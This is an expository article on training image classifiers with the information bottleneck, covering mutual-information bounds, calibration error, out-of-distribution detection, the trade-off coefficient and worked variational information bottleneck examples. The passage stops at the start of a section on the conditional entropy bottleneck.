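# Training Classifiers with the Information Bottleneck: Compression, Accuracy, Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection

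## What the objective asks of a classifier, and how its confidence is judged

The information bottleneck trains a model to keep the part of its input that helps to predict something else and drop the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* as a general definition of relevant information in a signal, and later researchers turned it into a training objective for neural networks. In a classifier, the objective rewards the network's internal representation for predicting the label and penalises it for carrying other information about the input, with a single coefficient setting the balance. Researchers hoped this would improve accuracy, make the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely, and help it flag inputs unlike its training data.

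### What a ten-class classifier has to keep

Fashion-MNIST is the standard data set for training a network to sort small greyscale pictures of clothing into ten types, such as trousers, coats and sandals. It has 6,000 training pictures of each type. The network turns each picture X into an internal representation Z, which is a list of numbers, and a final layer predicts the label Y from Z. Z needs only enough information to tell the ten types apart. It can leave out details such as the print on a shirt or the length of a handbag's handle, unless they help distinguish one type from another.

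Information theory puts numbers on this. The entropy of the label is the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the picture:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the ten types are equally common, H(Y) is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Mutual information is the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

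H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing Z. Suppose Z always narrows the garment down to two equally likely types, say shirt or coat. The remaining uncertainty is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so Z carries 1.61 nats about the label out of a possible 2.30.

The network computes Z from the picture alone. The label steers training, but it is not an input, so for a given picture Z offers no further clue to Y. The shorthand for this is the chain Y–X–Z, and it has a consequence, the data-processing inequality. In words, processing a picture cannot add information about its label:

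I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)  and  I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

A representation Z is "sufficient" when it reaches the first ceiling, I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) notes that if label information were the only goal, an exact copy of the picture, Z = X, would always be optimal but useless. The goal is therefore the sufficient representation that keeps the least information about X, which statisticians call the minimal sufficient statistic. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) presents the bottleneck as a relaxed version of the search for this statistic.

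### The objective

Tishby and his co-authors came to the problem from lossy compression. The classical theory there looks for the shortest code that keeps distortion under some limit, but somebody has to supply the measure of distortion first. For speech, nobody knows exactly which components of the sound matter to a listener. A transcript, on the other hand, has far lower entropy than the sound wave and still contains all the words. So Tishby and colleagues let a second variable decide what matters. Pick the transcript as that variable and the words become relevant; pick the speaker's identity and the voice does. In classification the second variable is the label. The method then looks for the encoder, the rule that turns x into z, that minimises

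L = I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z)

The first term penalizes all the information Z contains about the picture, and the second rewards any information Z contains about the label. The prediction weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and its inverse λ = 1/β is the weight on compression.

The first term charges for label information too, which looks odd, since the second term pays for the same thing. A short derivation separates the two. The chain rule of mutual information allows one to count what Z contains about X and Y together in either order:

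I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

Because of the chain Y–X–Z, the term I(Y;Z|X) is zero. That leaves

I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is what Z would still reveal about the picture to someone who already had the label. This is the part irrelevant to the task. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, builds a training objective directly on this split. Putting it back into the original objective gives

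L = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1)·I(Y;Z)

So each nat of irrelevant information costs one unit, and each nat of label information earns β − 1.

### How much is surplus

In the example with ten balanced classes, if each picture has one unambiguous label, then I(X;Y) equals H(Y), and a perfect representation needs 2.30 nats. Suppose the network's representation has a rate, a computable stand-in for I(X;Z), of 15 nats. Even if Z contains all the information about the label, the other 15 − 2.30 = 12.70 nats don't help with the task.

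Information of 12.7 nats is enough to single out one item among about 330,000 equally likely ones. Fashion-MNIST has only 6,000 training pictures per garment type, so a representation of this size could, in principle, distinguish every training picture from every other.

Fifteen nats is not unusually high either. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues got their best results when the rate was between 10 and 100 bits, or about 7 to 69 nats. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) reports a much lower average, just over 6 nats, for a network tested at eight compression settings on four ten-class image sets. These rates are upper bounds on I(X;Z), so the true surplus may be smaller than the subtraction suggests. At the low end, Fischer trained Fashion-MNIST models in which a lower-bound estimate of I(X;Z) settled at 2.3 nats,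 the theoretical minimum.

What is in the surplus? Some of it is nuisance, meaning variation in the input that has nothing to do with the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, give medical images as the typical case: the acquisition conditions, the background and the individual patient's appearance all vary a great deal without changing the diagnosis. They cite an earlier result by Achille and Soatto which limits how much of this a representation can absorb. If a nuisance N is independent of the label and Z is sufficient, then

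I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

In the example, Z could hold up to 12.7 nats about the lighting. At a rate of 2.30 nats it could hold none.

However, two encoders with the same I(X;Z) of 15 nats can divide that information differently. One might hold 2.30 nats about the label and 12.70 of surplus, while another holds 1.61 and 13.39. A penalty on I(X;Z) is the same for both, and only the prediction term favours the first. Zhang and colleagues prove that encoders with the same total can differ in this way, and they argue for a second penalty on I(X;Z|Y) alone.

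### Calibration

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence in the prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with a simple case: out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every confidence level p:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p

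No finite test set can check every value of p, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A test on 1,000 pictures, with two bins, might come out like this:

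| Confidence bin | Pictures | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.5 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06. Over the whole test, the mean confidence is 0.84 and the accuracy is 0.82. They differ by just 0.02 because the model is underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, so the errors partly cancel. The absolute value in the ECE formula prevents this cancellation, but it also discards the direction of the error, a weakness that *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. A model with the same confidences but accuracies of 0.30 in the lower bin and 1.00 in the upper one would also have an ECE of 0.06, but it would be overconfident in the lower bin and underconfident in the upper one.

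A useless model can also have a low ECE. A classifier that ignores the image and always gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time on balanced data, so its ECE is zero. An ECE figure therefore means little without the accuracy next to it, especially for the bottleneck, where too much compression produces this very classifier.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

ECE measures calibration on inputs of the kind the network trained on. Given a handwritten digit, the clothing classifier will still divide its probability among its ten clothing classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging such an input as coming from a different source than the training data.

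A detector scores how strange each input is and flags those above a threshold. The score might be based on low confidence, the distance between Z and the representations of the training pictures, or, in a network with a bottleneck, the rate of the single input. Lowering the threshold catches more strange inputs but raises more false alarms, so a result at one threshold is a poor measure of the score. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the AUROC is the probability that a random strange input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar pictures score 1, 2 and 4, and two strange ones score 3 and 5. The strange picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or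 83%. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100%, and an uninformative one has 50%.

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular data sets, and the choice of out-of-distribution inputs can make the task easy or hard. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) tested Fashion-MNIST classifiers on random noise, handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST images flipped left to right or upside down. They expected the flipped images to be harder to detect, because flipping preserves all of an image's mirror-invariant statistics.

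### Why discarding information might help, and why it might hurt

The case for compression starts from overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one on a set of 100 image classes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They explain this by arguing that once a network gets nearly all its training pictures right, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. They also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well after it stopped improving accuracy. Surplus information plausibly adds to this overconfidence, since a network that can identify each training picture can be certain about it for reasons that do not apply to new ones. Fischer hypothesises more broadly that overconfidence, poor OOD detection and the memorising of random labels all come, at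 least in part, from retaining too much information about the training data. Alemi and colleagues add two reasons specific to bottleneck networks. First, Z is random, so a prediction averages over several draws of Z and behaves somewhat like the vote of an ensemble, which tends to be well calibrated. Second, the rate of each input measures how far its code lies from a learned reference distribution, which makes it a rough density estimate and so a natural OOD score.

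The argument against compression is that a discarded feature cannot reveal an out-of-distribution input. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for training sets that come from one visual domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict which disease it shows. Information about the domain therefore falls into I(X;Z|Y), the term that the objective penalises, and the minimal sufficient representation contains none of it. A classifier with this representation could not use the domain to reject a photograph of a street sign. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) extends the argument to training without labels, arguing that compression removes some feature whatever the objective, so detection must fail on some set of out-of-distribution inputs. Common benchmarks may not include that set.

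The experiments support a milder version of this. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained classifiers on single-domain data sets, including satellite images, tissue samples and food, and averaged the results over ten of them. When low confidence was used to detect images from entirely different domains, a standard network reached an AUROC of 87.4%. A nearest-neighbour score on the frozen features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained on varied images, reached 99.6%. The classifier did better on unseen classes from the same domain, with 78.3% against 65.1% for the frozen features, which lack the fine class detail. Their follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), reports that in six of eight data sets the variation in the features had shrunk to about as many directions as there were classes. Both confidence scores and distance scores lose sensitivity when that happens.

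The 2025 study inferred how much domain information the networks kept from how well detection worked, rather than measuring it, but a detector may also fail to use information that is there. These classifiers were trained on labels without an explicit bottleneck penalty, so the results concern what ordinary training loses. The experiments did not include raising λ to see whether detection got worse.

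## The trade-off coefficient and its limits

### The slope of the information curve

How much a representation gives up when λ rises depends on the data. To see this, plot every possible encoder as a point, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Y;Z) on the vertical one. The upper edge of the region that these points fill is the information curve:

F(b) = max I(Y;Z) over all encoders with I(X;Z) ≤ b

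The curve starts at zero and never falls. It is also concave, so as b grows, each extra nat kept about a picture adds no more information about its label than the one before.

Encoders that share the same value c of the objective I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z) all lie on one straight line:

I(Y;Z) = λ·I(X;Z) − λc

Every such line has slope λ, and a lower c moves the line up, so minimising the objective means sliding the line upwards until it is just about to leave the curve. Where the curve is smooth, F′(b) = λ at the last point of contact. At λ = 0.25, keeping a little more information about the picture is worthwhile as long as each extra nat brings at least a quarter of a nat about the label.

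### When the best representation is empty

If the line is steeper than the curve everywhere, it touches the curve only at the origin, where Z carries no information at all. This always happens when λ is greater than 1. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;Z) is at least I(Y;Z), so

I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z) ≥ (1 − β)·I(Y;Z)

For β ≤ 1, the objective I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z) is never negative. An encoder that ignores its input scores zero, so it minimizes the objective. This is the only optimum when β < 1, but at β = 1 it ties with every encoder for which I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z).

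Learning can also fail when λ is well below 1. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, call a data set learnable at a given β if some encoder gets the objective below zero. They show that the lowest such β is the inverse of the curve's slope at the origin. If that slope is 0.36, meaning that the first information kept about the picture yields 0.36 nats about the label per nat, the empty representation is optimal at any λ above 0.36.

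Noisy labels flatten the curve in this way. To estimate the threshold, Wu and colleagues look for a group of inputs Ω whose labels are unusually predictable, and compute

β₀(Ω) = (1/p(Ω) − 1) / (Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1)

where p(Ω) is the share of all inputs that belong to the group. Learning is possible at any β above the smallest value of β₀(Ω). Take two equally common classes with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and let Ω be everything that truly belongs to one class. The numerator is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The denominator is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. The threshold is 1/0.36, or 2.78. For a flip rate q, the same sum gives 1/(1 − 2q)².

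They tested this on artificial data consisting of two well-separated clouds of points with flipped labels. They trained a variational information bottleneck (VIB) network, which uses a noisy encoder and penalises the rate in place of I(X;Z), at each of many values of β and recorded the value at which I(X;Z) first rose above zero.

| Labels flipped | Predicted threshold β | Observed threshold β | Largest workable λ (predicted) |
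|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 2.74 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 25.0 | 24.7 | 0.04 |
| 48% | 625 | 599 | 0.0016 |

However, the average noise rate can be a poor guide to the threshold, which depends on the easiest group in the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Wu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels and still predicted a threshold of only 1.048. This is probably because the noise mostly swapped similar classes, such as cats with dogs or cars with trucks, and seldom relabelled a vehicle as an animal, so the labels still separated vehicles from animals almost cleanly.

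The experiment matched the prediction only when the researchers lowered β gradually during training. With this architecture, a network trained from scratch did not begin to learn until β passed 2.5. The researchers therefore started all 73 networks at β = 100 and lowered β to its target over 10,000 training steps. The lowest β that then gave better than chance performance was 1.048, so training from scratch had missed a useful representation that existed between 1.048 and 2.5. This may be because, as one of the paper's lemmas shows, the empty representation is a stationary point of the objective at every β, so a network close to it gets almost no gradient to move away.

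After β passes the first threshold, the network learns in stages as β increases. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, found further thresholds where accuracy jumps suddenly, and showed that the network begins learning new classes at each one. Their theory predicted the order in which a network learns the MNIST digits, as well as the most prominent accuracy jumps on CIFAR-10.

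### A case with an exact formula

There is one family of problems for which the whole curve can be written down. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, worked it out for X and Y that are jointly Gaussian, which makes the "label" a continuous quantity. In the simplest version X and Y are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation r. The best encoder multiplies X by a gain a and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1, which gives

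I(X;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²)

I(Y;Z) = ½ ln(1 + a²) − ½ ln(1 + (1 − r²)a²)

Only the gain is left to choose. The derivative of the objective with respect to a² has the same sign as

(1 − βr²) + (1 − r²)a²

If β is at most 1/r², this is never negative, so any gain above zero makes the objective worse and the optimum is a = 0. If β is larger, the objective falls at first and then rises, with its minimum at

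a² = (βr² − 1) / (1 − r²)

For r = 0.8 the threshold is 1/0.64, or 1.56. At β = 4, a² is 1.56/0.36 = 4.33. The optimum then keeps ½ ln 5.33 = 0.84 nats about X and 0.37 nats about Y. X contains −½ ln(1 − r²) = 0.51 nats about Y, so this encoder discards more than a quarter of the available information about the label. The slope of the curve at that point is 0.25, equal to λ, as expected.

With many inputs, the problem splits into separate directions, each with its own correlation and its own threshold 1/r². This is what happens with two directions, one with r = 0.8 and the other with r = 0.5:

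| β | λ | r = 0.8: nats about X | r = 0.8: nats about Y | r = 0.5: nats about X | r = 0.5: nats about Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2.59 | 0.51 | 1.75 | 0.14 |

The weaker direction carries no information until β exceeds 4. Raising β from 10 to 100 adds 1.20 nats about X in each direction but only 0.05 nats about Y. Tavakoli and Bose emphasise that the directions are the same at every β and only the gains change. Some of the methods that cover many coefficients with one training run build on this observation.

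### When the input determines the label

The Gaussian curve bends smoothly, so each λ below the threshold selects a different point on it. Ordinary classification data do not behave this way. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the case in which the label is a function of the input, Y = f(X). They argue that most real training sets are of this type, if only because each picture appears once, with one label. Even a wrong label fits this case if it stays fixed, since a large enough network can memorise it.

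For any encoder, I(Y;Z) is at most I(X;Z) and at most H(Y). When the input determines the label, both limits can be reached. Let Z be a copy of the label with probability α and a blank otherwise. Since Z depends on the input only through the label, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) both equal α·H(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, the point (I(X;Z), I(Y;Z)) moves along a straight line of slope 1 to the corner where both equal H(Y). Beyond the corner, the curve is flat because there is nothing more to learn about the label.

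On the rising part, with b nats kept, the objective is (1 − β)b. For any β above 1, this falls as b increases until the corner. Beyond the corner, the objective is b − β·H(Y), which rises with b. Every β above 1 therefore has the same solution, the corner. With ten balanced classes, λ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001 all lead to a representation with 2.30 nats about the picture and 2.30 about the label. This is a good solution because it has all the label information and no surplus, and almost any λ will produce it. But changing λ no longer controls how much the representation is compressed.

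Two values are exceptions. At λ = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. At λ = 0, which is ordinary training without a penalty, every point on the flat part is equally good, so the objective does not limit the surplus.

A little label noise changes this only slightly. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that if the data are within a small distance ε of being deterministic, all the solutions lie within −ε ln ε of the corner, up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.01, −ε ln ε is roughly 0.05 nats.

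Another difficulty is that the blank-or-copy encoder is optimal at every point on the rising line, even though it compresses by discarding the label at random. It reaches the same two information values as an encoder that merges border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, so the objective does not favour the second encoder, as one might hope it would.

### Squaring the penalty

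The corner traps the solution because both the penalty and the curve are straight lines. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest penalising the square of the information instead, which means maximising

I(Y;Z) − λ₂·I(X;Z)²

On the rising line, the objective is b − λ₂b², which has its maximum at b = 1/(2λ₂). Each nat now adds a larger penalty than the one before, so the optimum moves along the line as λ₂ changes. Setting λ₂ to 0.5 should give 1 nat, and 0.25 should give 2. With ten balanced classes, any λ₂ below about 0.22 puts the optimum at the corner.

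An experiment on MNIST compared the two penalties, using a network whose representation had only two noisy units so that it could be plotted. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed one with about 8 nats of information at λ = 0, the corner, and total collapse. The squared penalty produced a range of solutions in which the ten digits merged into fewer clusters as λ₂ rose, from ten at λ₂ = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0.

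These networks compressed more than the formula predicts. At λ₂ = 0.5, one cluster held eight digits while the digits 1 and 7 each had their own, which gives about 0.64 nats instead of the predicted 1 nat. At λ₂ = 0.2, the theory puts the optimum at the corner where all ten digits are separate, but the network had only six clusters. The groupings also had little meaning, and other runs at the same setting merged different digits.

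Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that the square can be replaced by any penalty u(I(X;Z)) where u is increasing and strictly convex. They also show that the multiplier F′(b)/u′(b) reaches a chosen point b on a known curve. One of their penalties is a steep exponential, exp(η(I(X;Z) − b*)), where b* is the amount of information wanted. With η = 200 and a target on the rising line, the optimum is at b* − ln(200λ₂)/200, so multipliers of 0.01 and 10 give optima only 0.035 nats apart. In their experiments, the method reached about 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on a set of questions sorted by type, for a range of multipliers. Users can therefore choose the compression level directly instead of searching for a good coefficient.

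It did not remove every irregularity. In their MNIST networks, the label information still changed in steps, which matched the number of clusters. Their encoder adds Gaussian noise to a computed value, which cannot imitate the random blank-or-copy scheme, so the network has to merge whole classes. They did not prove that the clusters cause the steps.

### Why the coefficient still matters in training

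Tuning λ between 0 and 1 matters in practice, although the theory for deterministic labels implies that it should be pointless. In the MNIST experiment of Kolchinsky and colleagues, for instance, the collapse came at λ of about 0.45 rather than 1. The possible causes they list include the difficulty of optimising the objective, errors in estimating I(X;Z) and the limited form of the encoder.

The most important reason the trade-off returns when every input has one definite label is probably that networks minimise a bound on the objective. Tavakoli and Bose prove that the trainable loss exceeds the true objective unless the rate's reference distribution matches the actual distribution of Z and the decoder is exact. Suppose there are two balanced classes and the encoder puts them at +m and −m, with noise of variance 1 around each. If the reference is a standard normal distribution, the rate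 is m²/2. At m = 3 the classes hardly overlap and the rate is 4.5 nats, though Z has at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. The rate grows without limit as the classes move apart, so each λ has its own best distance between them. A larger λ pushes the classes closer together, until they overlap so much that Z no longer reliably identifies the label.

The network's capacity has a similar effect. In Wu and colleagues' MNIST tests with noisy labels, networks with 128 units per hidden layer began to learn at a higher β than networks with 512. A small network cannot predict the label exactly, so the label is in effect partly random for that network, and the curve it can reach is lower and less steep than the ideal one.

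The coefficient also matters because training data are finite, and the corner describes the training set rather than performance on new inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei review a result for discrete representations showing that, with n training examples, the error in estimating the information terms is at most of order |Z|·ln n/√n, where |Z| is the number of distinct values Z can take. A larger β allows more distinct values, so the best β for new data is finite, and the bound favours stronger compression when examples are few. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the error, it supports tuning β but does not determine its value.

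### Converting between notations

Papers use different symbols for the coefficient on the compression term. Alemi and colleagues, who introduced VIB, call it β, as do Kolchinsky and colleagues and Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues. It is λ in the table below.

Two other parameters need a formula. Fischer describes the strength of the conditional entropy bottleneck with

ρ = ln(β − 1)

which puts ρ = 0 at β = 2, where a nat of irrelevant information and a nat of label information have equal weight. He treats this as the natural target for deterministic labels and expects lower values of ρ to lose label information and higher ones to let in surplus. In the ideal case every finite ρ has the corner as its optimum, so these differences have to come from the bounds and the limits of the network. He also gives a practical argument for ρ = 0. Label information enters his loss through two separate estimates,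 and weighting them differently can leave them in disagreement at the end of training.

The other parameter is γ, from Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. Their invertible networks model the density of the whole input, so the compression term grows with the number of input dimensions. Dividing it by that number brings it to about the same size as the label term, and the coefficient becomes

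γ = β / (number of input dimensions)

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, which makes 3,072 dimensions.

| β | λ = 1/β | ρ = ln(β − 1) | γ on CIFAR-10 | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −∞ | 0.0003 | The empty representation is optimal from here down |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0007 | Fischer's target for deterministic labels |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.0013 | The Gaussian example |
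| 8.39 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.0027 | A milder conditional entropy bottleneck |
| 154 | 0.0065 | 5.03 | 0.05 | Lowest γ at which the VIB of Ardizzone and colleagues converged |
| 3,072 | 0.0003 | 8.03 | 1 | Ardizzone and colleagues' preferred setting |

These conversions are exact, but the same λ can compress different models by very different amounts. At γ = 1, λ is only 0.0003. That penalty would be negligible on a representation with 15 nats, but it is substantial in an invertible network, where λ multiplies a sum over all 3,072 dimensions. Networks of the same type can also differ widely. On CIFAR-10, the VIB that Ardizzone and colleagues trained for comparison stopped converging once λ rose above about 0.0065, while the one that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch, on noisier labels, could learn at λ up to about 0.4.

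## Training with a noisy encoder

A neural network cannot evaluate either information term in the objective directly. The compression term is an average over pictures and their representations:

I(X;Z) = E[ ln p(z|x)/p(z) ]

The encoder supplies p(z|x). The denominator p(z) is how common the representation z is across all pictures. It is the integral of p(x)·p(z|x) over every picture that could occur, and nobody has a formula for p(x). The prediction term has the same problem, because the true label probabilities p(y|z) depend on the same integral. Exact solutions exist for small discrete data sets and for Gaussian variables, but Alemi and colleagues note that the iterative algorithm for the discrete case is infeasible for deep networks.

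Another difficulty is that I(X;Z) is infinite for an ordinary network when the input varies continuously. The network always maps the same picture to the same Z, so the exact value of Z holds unlimited detail about the picture. *Class-Conditional Compression and Disentanglement* (Amjad and Geiger, 2019) starts from this result and turns to networks with noise. A noisy Z can narrow down the input only so far, which keeps I(X;Z) finite.

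The variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues uses a noisy encoder and replaces each information term with a bound that the network can compute. Training pushes I(X;Z) down, so that term needs an upper bound, which forces I(X;Z) to fall if the bound falls far enough. A lower bound could fall without any change in I(X;Z). Training pushes I(Y;Z) up, so that term needs a lower bound for the same reason. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* reports that lower bounds become badly biased or very noisy when the information is large. That should matter little here, since I(Y;Z) cannot exceed 2.30 nats with ten balanced classes.

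### The two bounds

Both bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = E[ ln p/q ], averaged over draws from p

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

For the prediction term, let q(y|z) be the probability that the network's own classifier gives to label y. Swapping it in for the true p(y|z) leaves a divergence behind:

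I(Y;Z) = H(Y) + E[ln p(y|z)] = H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z)] + E[D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))]

Dropping the divergence can only lower the total, so

I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) + E[ln q(y|z)] = H(Y) − CE

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. A ten-class network with a cross-entropy of 0.30 nats therefore has at least 2.00 nats of label information in Z.

For the compression term, let r(z) be a reference distribution that the researcher chooses, such as a standard normal. Swapping it in for p(z) gives

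I(X;Z) = E[ ln p(z|x)/r(z) ] − D(p(z)‖r(z))

Dropping the divergence now raises the total, so

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) ] = R

This is the rate, the average divergence between the encoder's output distribution for a picture and the reference. Together the two bounds give

I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z) ≤ R + β·CE − β·H(Y)

The entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. Dividing the rest by β gives the VIB loss:

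loss = CE + λ·R

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) proposes a different upper bound. It replaces the constant H(Y) with the entropy of the classifier's predictions, which adds a reward for less confident predictions.

### One training step

In the smallest possible case, the representation has one unit and there are two classes, A and B. Here λ is 0.1. The classifier gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−4z)), so it favors A when z is positive. The training picture belongs to A.

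1. Encode. The network computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ from the picture. Say μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.
2. Sample. Draw a noise value ε from a standard normal distribution and set z = μ + σε. With ε = −0.6, z is 0.7.
3. Classify. At z = 0.7 the probability of A is 0.943, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.943 = 0.059.
4. Compute the rate. Against a standard normal reference, it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) = ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82 nats.
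5. Weight and add. The loss is 0.059 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.141.
6. Update. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight in the network and take a small step downhill.

The second step uses the reparameterisation trick, which puts the randomness in ε. Because ε doesn't depend on any weight, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, and the gradient can pass through it. If the network drew z directly from its distribution, the gradient could not pass back through the draw. Alemi and colleagues point out that a single draw per picture gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. In practice, each training step averages the loss over a batch of pictures.

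In this example, λ also determines whether the update moves the mean towards or away from zero. The cross-entropy has a slope of −0.229 with respect to μ, since a larger mean makes class A more certain. The weighted rate has a slope of +0.1, so the sum is negative and the update moves μ further from zero. At λ = 0.3 the slopes would add up to +0.071, and the update would move μ towards zero, where the two classes overlap.

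Of the 0.82 nats, 0.50 come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from narrowing the spread to half that of the reference. An output with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would have zero penalty and carry no information. Halving σ again, to 0.25, would raise the penalty to 1.42 nats, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero. At λ = 0, training does not encourage noise, and Alemi and colleagues saw σ shrink towards zero, which made the network nearly deterministic.

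Real networks have many such units, and with independent noise and a standard normal reference, the total rate is the sum of the units' rates. In the original experiments on MNIST, the encoder had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 512 outputs, which served as the means and standard deviations of a 256-unit representation. If every unit had a rate of 0.82 nats, the total would be 209 nats, far above the 7 to 69 that worked best, so most units have to stay close to the reference. The design has changed little since. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) removes the last layer of ResNet-18, a standard image network, and feeds the remaining 512 features to two parallel linear layers, one for μ and one for ln σ². It also uses each unit's rate as a sign of how much the unit encodes.

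### Choosing the reference

The rate overstates I(X;Z) by exactly D(p(z)‖r(z)), so a reference that resembles the actual distribution of Z gives a tighter bound. The two-class example from the previous section makes the difference visible. The encoder put the classes at +3 and −3 with noise of variance 1, and Z held just under 0.69 nats. The rate depends on the reference:

| Reference r(z) | Rate in nats |
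|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.50 |
| One normal with the mean and variance of Z | 1.15 |
| Equal mixture of two normals at +3 and −3 | just under 0.69 |

A fixed standard normal is still the usual reference because it is simple. Alemi and colleagues used a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians in their 2018 study of uncertainty. Tavakoli and Bose instead fit a single Gaussian to each training batch and treat its mean and variance as constants when they compute the gradient. Because this reference changes from batch to batch, the rate is only a surrogate during training. For evaluation, they fit the reference on the training images and freeze it, which makes the rate an upper bound again.

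### Predicting by averaging

At test time the classifier has to turn a random Z into one set of probabilities, so it averages over S draws:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) Σ q(y|z_s)

In the example with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the classifier would give class A a probability of 0.98 at the mean. But some draws land near zero, where the classifier is unsure, and about 2% fall on the wrong side of zero, so the average probability over many draws is about 0.93. Averaging therefore lowers confidence most for pictures whose codes lie near a boundary between classes.

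Alemi and colleagues averaged over 12 draws from the encoder on MNIST and found that more brought no benefit. Their 2018 study used a few dozen. Averaging takes little extra computation because the large encoder runs once per picture, and only the sampling and the small classifier repeat. It helped at intermediate λ, but near the λ with the lowest error it helped little, and a single draw was enough.

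The early results are now mainly of historical interest. On MNIST, VIB had an error rate of 1.13% at λ = 0.001, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without it and 1.34% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers trained a small network on features from an existing model that had 80.4% accuracy. With VIB at λ = 0.01, the small network reached 80.12% accuracy, slightly below the existing model, at a rate of about 45 bits (31 nats). Without the penalty, it reached 78.87% at a rate above 10,000 bits.

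### Paying only for what the label does not explain

The rate charges for label information along with everything else. The chain rule in the first section showed how to separate the two:

I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)

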